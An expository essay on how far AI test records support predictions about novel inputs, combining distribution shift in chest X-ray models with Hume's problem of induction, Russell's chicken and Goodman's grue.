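# Does a good test record justify predictions about new inputs?

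## Test records and degrees of novelty

Developers usually test an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it goes into use. They give it inputs, look at what it does with each one, and count the results they find acceptable. The results are the system's test record. People run these tests to learn how the system will handle other inputs. For example, a hospital that buys software for reading chest X-rays wants to know how it will do with next week's patients, some of whom will differ from every patient in the test.

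The step from the record to the next patient has a simple form:

- System S behaved acceptably on inputs 1 to n.
- Therefore, S will behave acceptably on input x.

The conclusion does not follow by logic alone. S could do well on all n inputs and badly on x without any contradiction, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that inspecting an entirely new object reveals none of its effects. Still, people rely on such inferences constantly, and often rightly. Whether a particular inference is a good bet depends on S, the record and x. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls such an inference a projection and insists that warrant belongs to each projection, not to the test as a whole. Nobody can therefore say whether a test is good without specifying x. The same benchmark result may strongly support a prediction about further questions written to the same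 template and barely support one about open-ended professional work.

### Where the tested inputs come from

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself until it handles a large set of examples well. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that users have marked as spam or not spam. These messages are its training data. If the engineers keep one in ten marked messages out of the training data and later check the filter's verdicts on those messages alone, they have run a held-out test. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the US defence research agency DARPA established this practice in the late 1980s, when it needed a way to tell whether the research it funded was making progress.

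Each mailbox has its own mix of messages, such as six newsletters for every three personal letters and one fraud. A distribution describes that mix by giving the probability of each possible message. Inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each comes from the same unchanging distribution and none affects the choice of another. For example, somebody could draw i.i.d. messages by shuffling the whole mailbox, picking one blindfold, and putting it back before shuffling again. Fifty messages from a single fraud campaign are not i.i.d. draws from the mailbox. A wave of fake parcel notices in December would be a distribution shift, because the filter would then receive messages from a different distribution than the one it was tested on.

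These terms are enough to state the usual justification for a held-out test. Let $f$ be the model, let $x_i$ be a tested input with right answer $y_i$, and let $\ell$ measure the error on it (for instance, 0 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one). The record gives the empirical error

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

while the tester wants the expected error $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over the whole distribution of inputs $X$ and answers $Y$. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let the first number stand in for the second. The test data must be independent of the model (so nobody may train on them), they must be i.i.d., and there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. Nobody can test the i.i.d. assumption directly, however. It guides the collection of data, and it limits the population for which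 the estimate holds.

An example in Arjovsky (2019), a thesis titled *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, shows how tight that limit is. A translation program learns from United Nations documents. New UN documents count as in-distribution. Anything that differs statistically from the UN documents in any way is out of distribution, including requests from ordinary users, with their colloquial phrasing and longer or shorter sentences.

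### Five degrees of novelty

"Out of distribution" is therefore a very wide label. It covers a word that has become slightly more common as well as a language the program has never met, and it would be odd if a test record supported predictions about both equally well. A finer scale asks how x differs from the tested inputs:

1. x is a fresh draw from the tested source.
2. x belongs to a known kind of input, but the kinds now arrive in new proportions.
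3. x combines familiar features in a way that no tested input did.
4. x has a value beyond the tested range.
5. x has a feature, or belongs to a kind of situation, that the tests never contained.

A model that reads chest X-rays can receive inputs of all five degrees of novelty. Researchers mostly build such models from a few public archives, which Rafferty and Rajan (2025) describe in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. One of them, CheXpert, holds 224,316 images that Stanford Hospital took between October 2002 and July 2017. If a team trains a model on part of this archive and tests it on another part, a further image from the archive is novel to degree 1. An X-ray taken at Stanford Hospital today does not quite fit degree 1, because the scanners and the patients may have changed since 2017.

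Another archive, MIMIC-CXR, comes from a Boston hospital and contains a disproportionate number of intensive-care patients. Moving a model from there to an ordinary clinic changes the proportions of different kinds of patient (degree 2). When disease rates differ between hospitals but each disease looks the same on the image, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls the difference label shift. The model does exactly as well on each kind of patient as before, but a much smaller share of its alarms can be correct. In an invented example, a model flags 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 200 alarms, of which 160 are correct. In a clinic where 20 of 1,000 are ill, it raises 65, of which 16 are correct. Its overall error rate is lower in the clinic, at 5.3% rather than 8%, but the share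 of alarms that are correct falls from 80% to about 25%.

A well-known example of degree 3 involves collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays, so a model can score well by detecting the drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported that most of the pneumothorax images it examined contained drains, and that performance on cases without one was far worse than the overall result suggested. Those cases are the untreated patients, whom a missed diagnosis can hurt most. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) quotes earlier figures for one public archive in terms of AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without.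 Cases without drains were uncommon rather than absent, so these figures lie somewhere between degrees 2 and 3. In a pure example of degree 3, the model would have been trained only on collapsed lungs with drains and healthy lungs without them. Some of this problem remains in newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) found that MedCLIP's confidence in a pneumothorax was higher for unaffected patients with a drain than for unaffected patients without one, though it stayed below 0.25 for both groups and reached 0.35 to 0.41 for real cases.

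A difference in patients' age is an example of degree 4. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained models on four sets of adult X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children. Among children under eleven, the models raised false alarms more often the younger the child was (a correlation of −0.93 between age and false-positive rate), whichever adult set they were trained on. The false alarms occur because a child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's.

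How far x lies beyond the range seems to matter a great deal. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that a commercial tool built for adults gave clinically acceptable results on children, with better results at ages 7 to 14 than at 2 to 6. A scoping review, *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, describes a 2024 study in which adult software kept an AUC of at least 0.97 on children overall but detected only half of the collapsed lungs in those under two. Lowering the alarm threshold raised that share to only 60%.

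These cases also show that an input's degree of novelty depends on how one describes it. A healthy infant is outside the adult range in age, but the width of her heart relative to her chest may be well within it, similar to that of adults with heart disease. This is presumably why the models go wrong.

COVID-19 is an example of degree 5 for a model trained on CheXpert, because the CheXpert images end in 2017 and none of them shows the disease. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of classes absent from training a semantic shift. In early 2020, the model might still have usefully flagged the shadows on a COVID patient's lungs as pneumonia, but its record on older diseases did not measure whether it would.

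In practice, the degrees of novelty are mixed, because a new hospital has different patients, scanners and habits all at once, and published results vary accordingly. In *NeuroPlast*, a model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou classified 97.9% of images correctly within its own cohort and 79.5% in a collection from Qatar and Bangladesh. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* found that AUC fell by only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points when models trained on MIMIC-CXR were tested on images from two other institutions. The results differ partly because the measures differ. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the Guangzhou model also kept a high AUC (0.949) on the Qatar and Bangladesh images. Its cut-off failed there, giving false alarms for about four in ten healthy patients.

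The five degrees don't measure how likely a prediction is to be wrong, either. A patient one year older than anyone in the test is novel to degree 4, but a prediction about that patient is probably more reliable than one about an untreated collapsed lung, which is novel to degree 3.

### A rate, a single outcome, a promise

Suppose the X-ray model misread 50 of 1,000 test images. Someone may conclude that it will misread about 5% of future images. This claim is about a failure rate over many inputs, which is the kind of claim a held-out test can support if the conditions above hold.

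Somebody else may conclude that the model has a 95% chance of reading *this* patient's image correctly. That takes more, because an average can conceal very unequal chances. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in psychological testing, where the chance of success on item $i$ depends on the ability $\theta$ of whoever takes the test and on the difficulty $b_i$ of the item:

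$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(a_i(\theta-b_i)),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number $a_i$ sets how sharply success falls off as difficulty passes ability. With $a_i=1$, a system has a 95% chance of success on an item three units below its ability and a 5% chance on an item three units above it. On a test with equal numbers of both, the system averages 50%, although its chance on each item is either 95% or 5%. Predicting a single outcome therefore requires knowing something about the item as well as the average.

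The strongest conclusion someone can draw from a test record is that a certain failure never occurs. No finite number of passed tests can prove this for untried inputs, and a single counterexample refutes it. If a failure occurs at random once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, and ten million uses will produce it about ten times. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. People make such claims anyway, sometimes on grounds other than tests. Reynolds recounts that vendors of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (fabricated or false statements) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

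### What a system can do and what it tends to do

"Behaves acceptably" is also ambiguous, because a system may fail either because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability and does something else. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call a model's systematic tendencies its propensities. They imagine a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks and could produce the best allocation, but regularly doesn't because it has a bias about age or gender.

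More ability never hurts in their formalism, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. They therefore give each item an interval, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, and multiply two curves:

$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma(a(\theta-b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u-\theta)),$$

where $\theta$ is now the strength of the tendency and $A$ scales the peak to 1. One of their items offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. On average these options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system takes the long shot, a timid one takes the ten dollars, and only a system somewhere in between picks the best option. Tendencies that the team estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted better than either did separately. This is encouraging, but it covers four tendencies (one of them a preference for red over blue)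 that the team had deliberately pushed up or down. It may not carry over to a tendency that nobody induced and that shows itself only in rare situations.

Claims about what a system can do need different evidence from claims about what it tends to do. A single success on a hard task is strong evidence that a system can do it, unless luck or leaked answers explain the result. A failure is weaker evidence that it cannot. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this point by distinguishing competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. One result is weak evidence for or against a tendency, which depends on how often the behaviour occurs and under which conditions. If a chatbot told the truth in every test, it has shown that it can tell the truth. The prediction that it will keep doing so when the conditions change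 is a claim about what it tends to do, and the changed conditions are part of what makes the input x new.

### New to the tester, familiar to the system

The five degrees compare x with the *tested* inputs because the tester has access to those. But the system's behaviour comes from its training, and the training data may have contained things like x.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, learned from a vast number of captioned images. It recognised objects in sketches and paintings well, while older models trained mostly on photographs struggled, and many researchers took this as a sign that it coped with unfamiliar styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, reports at least 16 million sketches, paintings and similar renditions in a web collection of about 200 million images, of the kind such models learn from. Earlier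 work had removed near-copies of the test images from the collection, and CLIP had still done well, but other renditions in the same styles made up at least 6.4% of the cleaned set. When the team trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and no renditions (as far as their filter could tell), it did noticeably worse on renditions.

A tester who had never tried drawings before would have classed them as degree 5, seen CLIP succeed, and concluded that it could handle degree 5. Relative to CLIP's training data, the drawings were close to degree 1. That mistake would make the tester overconfident about CLIP when the next style really is absent from the training data. Leaked test questions are the narrowest version of this problem, and the CLIP case shows that deleting exact copies does not remove the wider one. Without access to the training data, a tester who sees only a correct answer cannot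 tell whether the system handled something new or had been trained on many similar inputs.

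## Hume on the entirely new object

David Hume claimed in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (first published in 1748) that inspecting a new object reveals none of its effects. The fourth section, *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, contains one argument about objects a person has never experienced and another about objects as familiar as bread. Readers often treat them as one argument. Peter Millican discusses them separately in his introduction to the *Enquiry* (Oxford University Press, 2007), and they have very different consequences for test records.

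### Adam and the water

Hume imagines Adam just after his creation, with perfect powers of reasoning and no experience. According to Hume, Adam could not infer from the clearness and fluidity of water that it would suffocate him, or from the light and warmth of a fire that it would burn him. Hume holds that, without exception, when an object is "entirely new" to someone, they cannot infer its effects from the qualities they perceive.

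His reason is that an effect is a different event from its cause. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, nothing in the first ball's motion shows that the second will move. Someone without experience could just as well imagine that both balls stop dead, or that the first bounces straight back. None of these outcomes is contradictory, so reasoning alone gives no ground for preferring one. People believe they could have predicted the result without experience only because they have watched things collide since infancy.

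Hume thinks people more readily admit that they know an effect only from experience when it depends on "intricate machinery or secret structure of parts". A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, surely fits this description, since it can have billions of adjustable numbers.

The new-object argument, however, applies only to someone who makes a prediction without consulting any past observation. A person who has watched animals drown in a muddy river is no longer in Adam's position when she first sees a clear lake. Hume is saying here that nothing except experience supports predictions, which makes this an argument in favour of testing.

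### Bread and the uniformity principle

Hume's argument about familiar objects concerns people who, unlike Adam, have experience of the object. Every loaf of a certain appearance has so far nourished the people who ate it, and they expect the next such loaf to nourish them too. Hume asks what supports that expectation. Past experience, he says, gives certain information about "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time" which it covered. Inferring that the next loaf will nourish them requires the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

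The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* has eight premises (P) and five conclusions (C). Here, a "demonstrative" argument uses reasoning alone, as in mathematics, and a "probable" argument draws on experience.

- P1: All arguments are either demonstrative or probable.
- P2: The inference to the next loaf presupposes the uniformity principle.
- P3: Demonstrative arguments establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
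- P4: One can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction.
- C1: So no demonstrative argument establishes the uniformity principle (from P3 and P4).
- P5: Every probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes it.
- P6: An argument for a principle must not presuppose that principle.
- C2: So no probable argument establishes the uniformity principle (from P5 and P6).
- C3: So no argument establishes it (from P1, C1 and C2).
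- P7: If no argument establishes it, no chain of reasoning connects the premises and conclusion of any inference that presupposes it.
- C4: So no chain of reasoning leads from past loaves to the next one (from P2, C3 and P7).
- P8: Without such a chain, the inference is not justified.
- C5: So the inference to the next loaf is not justified (from C4 and P8).

Hume supports P4 with things that anyone can imagine, such as snow that tastes of salt or trees that flourish in December and decay in May. P5 may look easier to resist, because past predictions from experience have mostly come true, which seems to be evidence that future ones will too. In the chapter *On Induction* of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell replied that people have experience of past futures but not of future futures. To infer the second from the first, they must assume that unchecked cases resemble checked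 ones.

Hume's uniformity argument applies to X-rays just as it does to loaves. It applies equally to a new image from the tested archive (degree 1) and to the first COVID patient (degree 5), so it gives no reason to trust the first prediction more than the second. A tester who cites it against predictions about strange inputs but still relies on predictions about ordinary ones is being inconsistent.

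### Which premise each reply denies

Immanuel Kant denied P3. He held that reasoning alone can establish some truths about the world, even though one could deny them without contradiction. He argued that nobody could have any experience without certain concepts, including causation.

David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster also look for an argument that does not depend on experience, but they claim only that its conclusion is probable. If a coin keeps landing heads, a bias in the coin becomes a better explanation than chance. In the same way, they argue, the best explanation of a regularity in nature is a law, and the law covers unobserved cases too. Critics ask why the law could not hold only for the region observed so far. Foster answers that such a law would be more mysterious. His answer is plausible for gravity but much less so for a trained model. Engineers adjusted the model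 until it did well on a particular collection of images, so it would hardly be mysterious if it did well only on that collection.

Samir Okasha and John Norton deny P5, on the ground that different predictions rest on different factual assumptions rather than on one shared principle.

P6 also has opponents, including James Van Cleve and David Papineau, who defend arguments like "inductive inferences have mostly succeeded, so they mostly succeed". The argument uses induction but doesn't assume as a premise that induction is reliable, and Van Cleve thinks a reliable rule can justify a belief before anyone has shown the rule to be reliable. But terrible rules can be defended in the same way. Somebody who always expects the opposite of what has mostly happened will mostly have been wrong, so by her own rule she should conclude that she is about to be right. Papineau concedes that his argument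 would not convert her. Defenders value the argument as a check that people's beliefs about induction are consistent.

The largest group of replies rejects P8. Peter Strawson argued that being reasonable means proportioning belief to the evidence, so asking whether induction in general is justified is like asking whether the legal system is legal. By the ordinary standards he describes, evidence is stronger the more favourable cases there are and the more varied their circumstances, which at least lets us rank test records. But Strawson treated whether induction will continue to succeed as a separate, factual question, and a hospital presumably wants that question answered.

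Hans Reichenbach defended induction as a good bet, without trying to prove that it works. If the frequency of some event settles down in the long run, a person who keeps updating on the observed frequency will eventually get close to the true value. He compared this person to a man who casts his net in an unexplored part of the sea because he is certain to catch nothing if he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Lange objected that this presumes trying has no downside. Trying out an X-ray model on patients may do serious harm, and the hospital can decline to use it. Gerhard Schurz develops Reichenbach's idea by applying induction to the prediction methods themselves. His strategy gives more weight to methods that have done well, and in the long run it does as well as the best method available, though that method may still be bad.

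Karl Popper accepted C5 and tried to explain science in a way consistent with it. He held that scientists make bold guesses and try to refute them, rather than extrapolating from observations. The standard objection is that many incompatible guesses survive any set of tests. If every collapsed lung in a test has a chest drain, "this model detects collapsed lungs" and "this model detects drains" both survive, and Popper's method gives no reason to act on one rather than the other.

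Even a fully successful reply to Hume would mostly restore general trust in predictions from experience. A tester would still have to work out which predictions a given test record supports.

### Sceptic or psychologist?

Interpreters disagree about whether Hume himself asserted C5. Don Garrett and David Owen think he stopped at C4. On their reading, he was advancing a "thesis in cognitive psychology" about how people come to expect things, and later readers added P8. Tom Beauchamp and Alexander Rosenberg hold that he was rejecting only the kind of justification that rationalist philosophers of his time hoped for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, as a difficulty for this narrower reading, that Hume attacks probable arguments as well as demonstrative ones. Millican thinks the result is scepticism about induction, but he denies that it makes Hume an irrationalist for whom any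 natural inference is as good as any other.

The text partly supports both sides. Section IV ends with a child who has burnt a finger on a candle and now avoids candles. Hume argues that no subtle chain of reasoning can be behind this, because a child could not follow it. This is a good argument about what *produces* the child's expectation but a poor argument that the expectation is unjustified, since adults might be able to justify it on grounds that the child has never heard of. But Hume also asks "what logic, what process of argument" protects anyone against a change in the hidden nature of things, which sounds like a demand for justification.

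The dispute between the psychological and sceptical readings matters less to testers than it might seem, because C4 holds on both. If a team has watched its model work for months and feels sure it will keep working, that confidence may come from habit, and it doesn't settle whether the prediction is a good one.

### Custom and resemblance

In Section V, *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume argues that these expectations come from custom, or habit, rather than reasoning. A newcomer to the world who sees one ball strike another cannot tell whether the second ball's motion is a coincidence. After seeing many collisions, she expects the motion as soon as she sees the impact, although she has learnt nothing about why it happens. Habit explains why a thousand cases persuade people when one case did not, even if the cases are exactly alike. Reason would draw the same conclusions from one circle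 as from all the circles in the universe, but a habit needs repetition to form.

Hume thinks people are lucky that nature gave them an instinct for forming expectations, because reasoning is slow and error-prone, while the instinct keeps their expectations in line with what happens. This arguably offers little reassurance about AI. People formed their habits around food, fire and other people, and there is no obvious reason why those habits should produce accurate expectations about a type of software that is a few years old.

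Section IX, *Of the Reason of Animals*, adds that the strength of these inferences varies. Where the causes are entirely similar, people treat the inference as certain. Where the similarity is less exact, the inference is weaker but keeps some force, "in proportion to the degree of similarity and resemblance". For example, when anatomists have shown that blood circulates in a frog or a fish, they have a strong presumption that it circulates in all animals. (The presumption was reasonable, but jellyfish have no blood.)

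This gives a different answer for each degree of novelty:

1. A fresh draw from the tested source is the closest thing to the next loaf. How much to expect still depends on the record. As Millican explains, Hume speaks of "proof" when past experience is uniform and of "probability" when it is mixed, and most test records are mixed.
2. When known kinds of input arrive in new proportions, each input resembles the tested ones as closely as before. The analogy therefore keeps its full strength for each patient, though not for totals such as the share of correct alarms.
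3. With a new combination of familiar features, resemblance points in two directions. An untreated collapsed lung is like the treated ones in the state of the lung, and like healthy lungs in having no drain beside it.
4. Beyond the tested range, the analogy weakens with distance. One of Hume's examples is a horse that has learnt how high it can leap and never attempts more. He doesn't say how quickly the analogy weakens, or promise that it does so smoothly.
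5. An input with a feature the tests never contained has the weakest support. If it resembles nothing in the record, the tester is back with Adam. Few real inputs go that far, and even the first COVID X-rays did not.

The untreated collapsed lung shows that the *amount* of resemblance is not enough to justify a prediction. Hume half acknowledges this. In a note to Section IX, he writes that the circumstance on which an effect depends is often mixed with others that are "foreign and extrinsic", and that separating them takes attention, accuracy and subtlety. He adds that even one experiment can support a prediction if it is free of them. By that standard, a small test on collapsed lungs without drains could be more useful to a hospital than thousands of extra images of collapsed lungs with drains.

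In Section IV, Hume allows that once experience has established a law of motion, we can use geometry to work out what the law implies for a machine of any size. An engineer with such a law can make predictions beyond the tested sizes with some confidence. Someone who knows only that an X-ray model did well on adults has no comparable law relating the model's outputs to age, so she has to rely on how much a child's chest looks like an adult's.

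A similar appearance can also mislead. Hume remarks that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. He says little about how people learn which resemblances to trust, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman later exposed this gap with an invented colour, "grue".

### Russell's chicken

Russell tells of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell's immediate purpose is to separate what causes an expectation from what justifies it. The feedings caused the chicken to expect food. Hume had already asked whether past experience like this also justifies the expectation.

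To show that the uniformity principle could fail, Hume imagines a change in the course of nature, like snow that burns. In the chicken's case, no law of nature changed, and the farmer presumably did what he had been planning all along. The chicken would have been wrong even if the uniformity principle were true, so even a complete solution to Hume's problem would not have prevented its mistake.

According to Russell, the chicken needed a more refined view of what is uniform. Science tries to replace rules that have exceptions with rules that have none. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" fails for balloons, while the laws of motion and gravitation cover both stones and balloons. For the chicken, the better rule would be something like "the farmer feeds a chicken until it is worth eating". Every feeding fits this rule and "the farmer feeds me every day" equally well, so another hundred feedings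 would not have helped the chicken choose between them, but learning what had happened to older chickens might have.

The last morning also looked as ordinary as possible, with the same man in the same yard, and by that description it was novel to degree 1. But if the chicken was heavier than on any earlier day, the morning may well have been novel to degree 4 by weight, which was presumably what the farmer cared about.

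It doesn't follow that the chicken reasoned badly. Russell insists that a probability is always relative to some data. A person who has seen only white swans may argue soundly that all swans are probably white, and the existence of black ones does not show that she misjudged her evidence. If she then learns that colour varies a lot within many species, the probability changes because her data have changed. Laplace's rule of succession turns a count of past successes into a probability for the next case, but it assumes that the cases are alike in the relevant respects. The chicken had no way to check that assumption, but a tester usually does, such as finding out how the test images were collected.

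### What is the new object in a test?

To apply the Adam argument to an AI system, one has to decide whether the water corresponds to the input, the system or the pairing of the two. The argument is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

Suppose the new object is the input, such as an infant's X-ray at a hospital whose software has a long record on adults. Hume is right that nobody can discover the software's verdict just by studying the image, because the verdict is a separate event that also depends on the software. But his argument rules out a prediction only if the person making it has no relevant experience. The hospital has plenty of experience with the software and with images that somewhat resemble this one, so its prediction may be weak but isn't arbitrary.

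Hume's argument is strongest when the system itself is the new object. Before anyone has run a newly trained model, its name, interface and general appearance reveal almost nothing about what it will do. Testers may still know how similar models turned out. Whether they could learn more by reading the network's internal numbers is a separate question, because Hume was writing about qualities that appear to the senses. After some test runs, the system is no longer entirely new and the argument no longer applies. But Hume also warns that a thing's hidden nature may change while its appearance stays the same. If a company replaces the model behind an unchanged website, the old test record describes a different system, and the argument can apply again, at least in part, without anyone noticing.

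The pairing is the most interesting case because both halves of it may be familiar. Hume asks who could give the ultimate reason why milk or bread is proper food for a man and not for a lion or a tiger. A person could know a great deal about baking and about lions and still have to find out what happens when a lion eats bread. Similarly, radiologists have read infants' X-rays for generations, and a hospital may have used its adult software for years, but none of that experience includes an observation of this software reading an infant's X-ray. This is easy to overlook because nothing in the situation looks new. A radiologist who finds the image easy to read may expect it to be easy for the software too, but she learnt which images are easy from human readers.

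Every untried input forms a new pairing with the system, even one drawn from the same archive as the test inputs. If that alone ruled out prediction, no test record would support any prediction, and past experience with bread would give us no reason to trust the next loaf. A pairing is *entirely* new only if nothing like it has occurred before. Otherwise, the strength of the prediction depends on how closely the new pairing resembles earlier ones in the respects that affect the system's output. For some of the models for detecting collapsed lungs, one of those respects was the presence of a chest drain, which a doctor comparing two patients' lungs would have had no reason to consider.

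## Which resemblances justify a prediction

Every new X-ray resembles the tested ones in some respects and differs from them in others. It may show the same disease in a younger patient, or the same kind of patient without a chest drain, and it arrived later than every tested image. Anyone who predicts from resemblance has to decide which of these similarities and differences matter.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Nelson Goodman (1983) agreed with Hume that good predictions follow past regularities, but complained that Hume never said which regularities. In one of the 1953 London lectures that the book grew out of, he told his audience that every word they had heard him say came before the final sentence of the lecture. That regularity had held without exception so far, but nobody expected it to hold for every word they would ever hear him say.

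The form of an inference doesn't show which regularities will continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) compares two inferences from one case to all cases. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all pieces do, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons.

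### Green and grue

Goodman's best-known example makes the problem harder to dismiss. Pick a future time t, such as the start of 2030, and suppose that every emerald anyone examines before t is green. Now define a new word:

- A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

An object does not have to change colour to be grue. An emerald that a jeweller examines in 2026 and finds green is grue, even if it stays green for ever. An emerald first examined in 2031 is grue only if it is blue.

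The argument then goes as follows:

1. Every emerald in the record is green, and someone examined it before t, so every emerald in the record is also grue.
2. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well.
3. They disagree about an emerald that nobody examines until after t. On the first hypothesis it will be green, and on the second it will be blue.
4. So if cases support a hypothesis merely by fitting it, the record supports both predictions equally.

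It is tempting to reply that a few thousand more emeralds would settle the matter. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows why they wouldn't. Let $G$ be the green hypothesis, $U$ the grue hypothesis and $E$ the record up to t. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(U\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid U)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(U)}.$$

Both hypotheses imply that every emerald examined before t is green, so $P(E\mid G)=P(E\mid U)=1$, and the evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* makes the same point about rival ways of continuing a series of numbers. Someone who initially thinks green is a thousand times as likely as grue will still think so after examining a million emeralds before t. The record can eliminate hypotheses that conflict with it, such as "all emeralds are red", but the preference for green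 over grue must come from something other than the record.

Trained models can agree on every test input and disagree on other inputs. A larger test of the same kind then doesn't help us choose between them. Nelson Goodman described the same problem with emeralds. He called a thing "grue" if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so examining more of them before then doesn't help us choose between the two hypotheses.

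The definition of "grue" mentions a date, and Rudolf Carnap proposed allowing only words whose definitions refer to no particular time or place. Goodman replied by defining a companion word, "bleen", for things that are either examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The two sets of definitions have the same form, so no test of a word's form can favour one over the other. Carnap's rule also excludes too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility*, "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" refers to a particular time, but that does not by itself disqualify it from induction.

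### Goodman's answer

Goodman's own solution relies on the history of the words. People have used "green", or other words for the same things, in a great many past predictions, while almost nobody has predicted anything with "grue". Goodman therefore calls "green" better *entrenched*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better-entrenched word overrides the other. He calls a hypothesis projectible if it has some cases in its favour, none against it and some still unchecked, and if it overrides every conflicting hypothesis that also meets those three conditions. If two conflicting hypotheses are equally entrenched, neither is projectible. New scientific terms are not ruled out, because a word can inherit entrenchment from related words.

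Goodman would reject the question of why the words people happen to have used should have any bearing on the color of emeralds. He thought that people justify rules of inference by bringing them into agreement with the particular inferences they accept, and justify particular inferences by bringing them into agreement with the rules, and that nobody can ask for more justification than this. On this view, however, a community that had always predicted with "grue" would be just as entitled to expect blue emeralds as we are to expect green ones. Entrenchment therefore describes which predictions people accept but gives them little reason to think that those predictions will come true.

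Goodman's criterion also rules out only the strange rival hypotheses. Doctors have used the terms "collapsed lung" and "chest drain" for generations, so when a test can't distinguish a model that detects collapsed lungs from one that detects chest drains, Goodman would count neither hypothesis as projectible. That seems right, but a hospital still has to find out which hypothesis is true.

Words for abilities raise a further problem when testers apply them to software. People have long used "understands contract law" to make successful predictions about each other, and someone who passes a law exam can usually do related work. A tester who applies the phrase to a chatbot relies on entrenchment that the phrase gained from those predictions about people. Goodman's rule about inheritance doesn't obviously cover this case, and we have little reason to assume that abilities that go together in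 people also go together in software.

### Simplicity

Researchers in machine learning tend to give a different answer. According to *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (Deng and Varzi, 2019), learning theory favors "green" because of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Ray Solomonoff made this precise in 1964 by giving a hypothesis whose shortest description takes $L$ bits a starting probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. A hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times as probable.

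But the length of a description depends on the language. English has a short word for "green" and needs a whole sentence to express "grue", while the reverse is true in Goodman's other language. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein 2020) proves more generally that, for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data so far, someone can construct a language that puts their description lengths in any chosen order. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the construction works after any finite number of observations. None of these languages is simplest in itself, because each counts as simplest when people use it to describe the others.

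Defenders of simplicity have a good partial reply. If $L_A(h)$ and $L_B(h)$ are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of $h$ in two such languages, then

$$|L_A(h)-L_B(h)|\le c,$$

where $c$ depends on the two languages but not on $h$. The reason is that anyone can turn a description in one language into a description in the other by putting a fixed translation manual in front of it. A bad choice of language is therefore a limited handicap, which enough evidence will overcome.

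But $c$ can be enormous, and only evidence on which the hypotheses disagree helps to overcome it. For green and grue, all such evidence comes after t. According to the reply, a learner will eventually recover from a bad start, but the hospital also wants correct predictions for the first infants.

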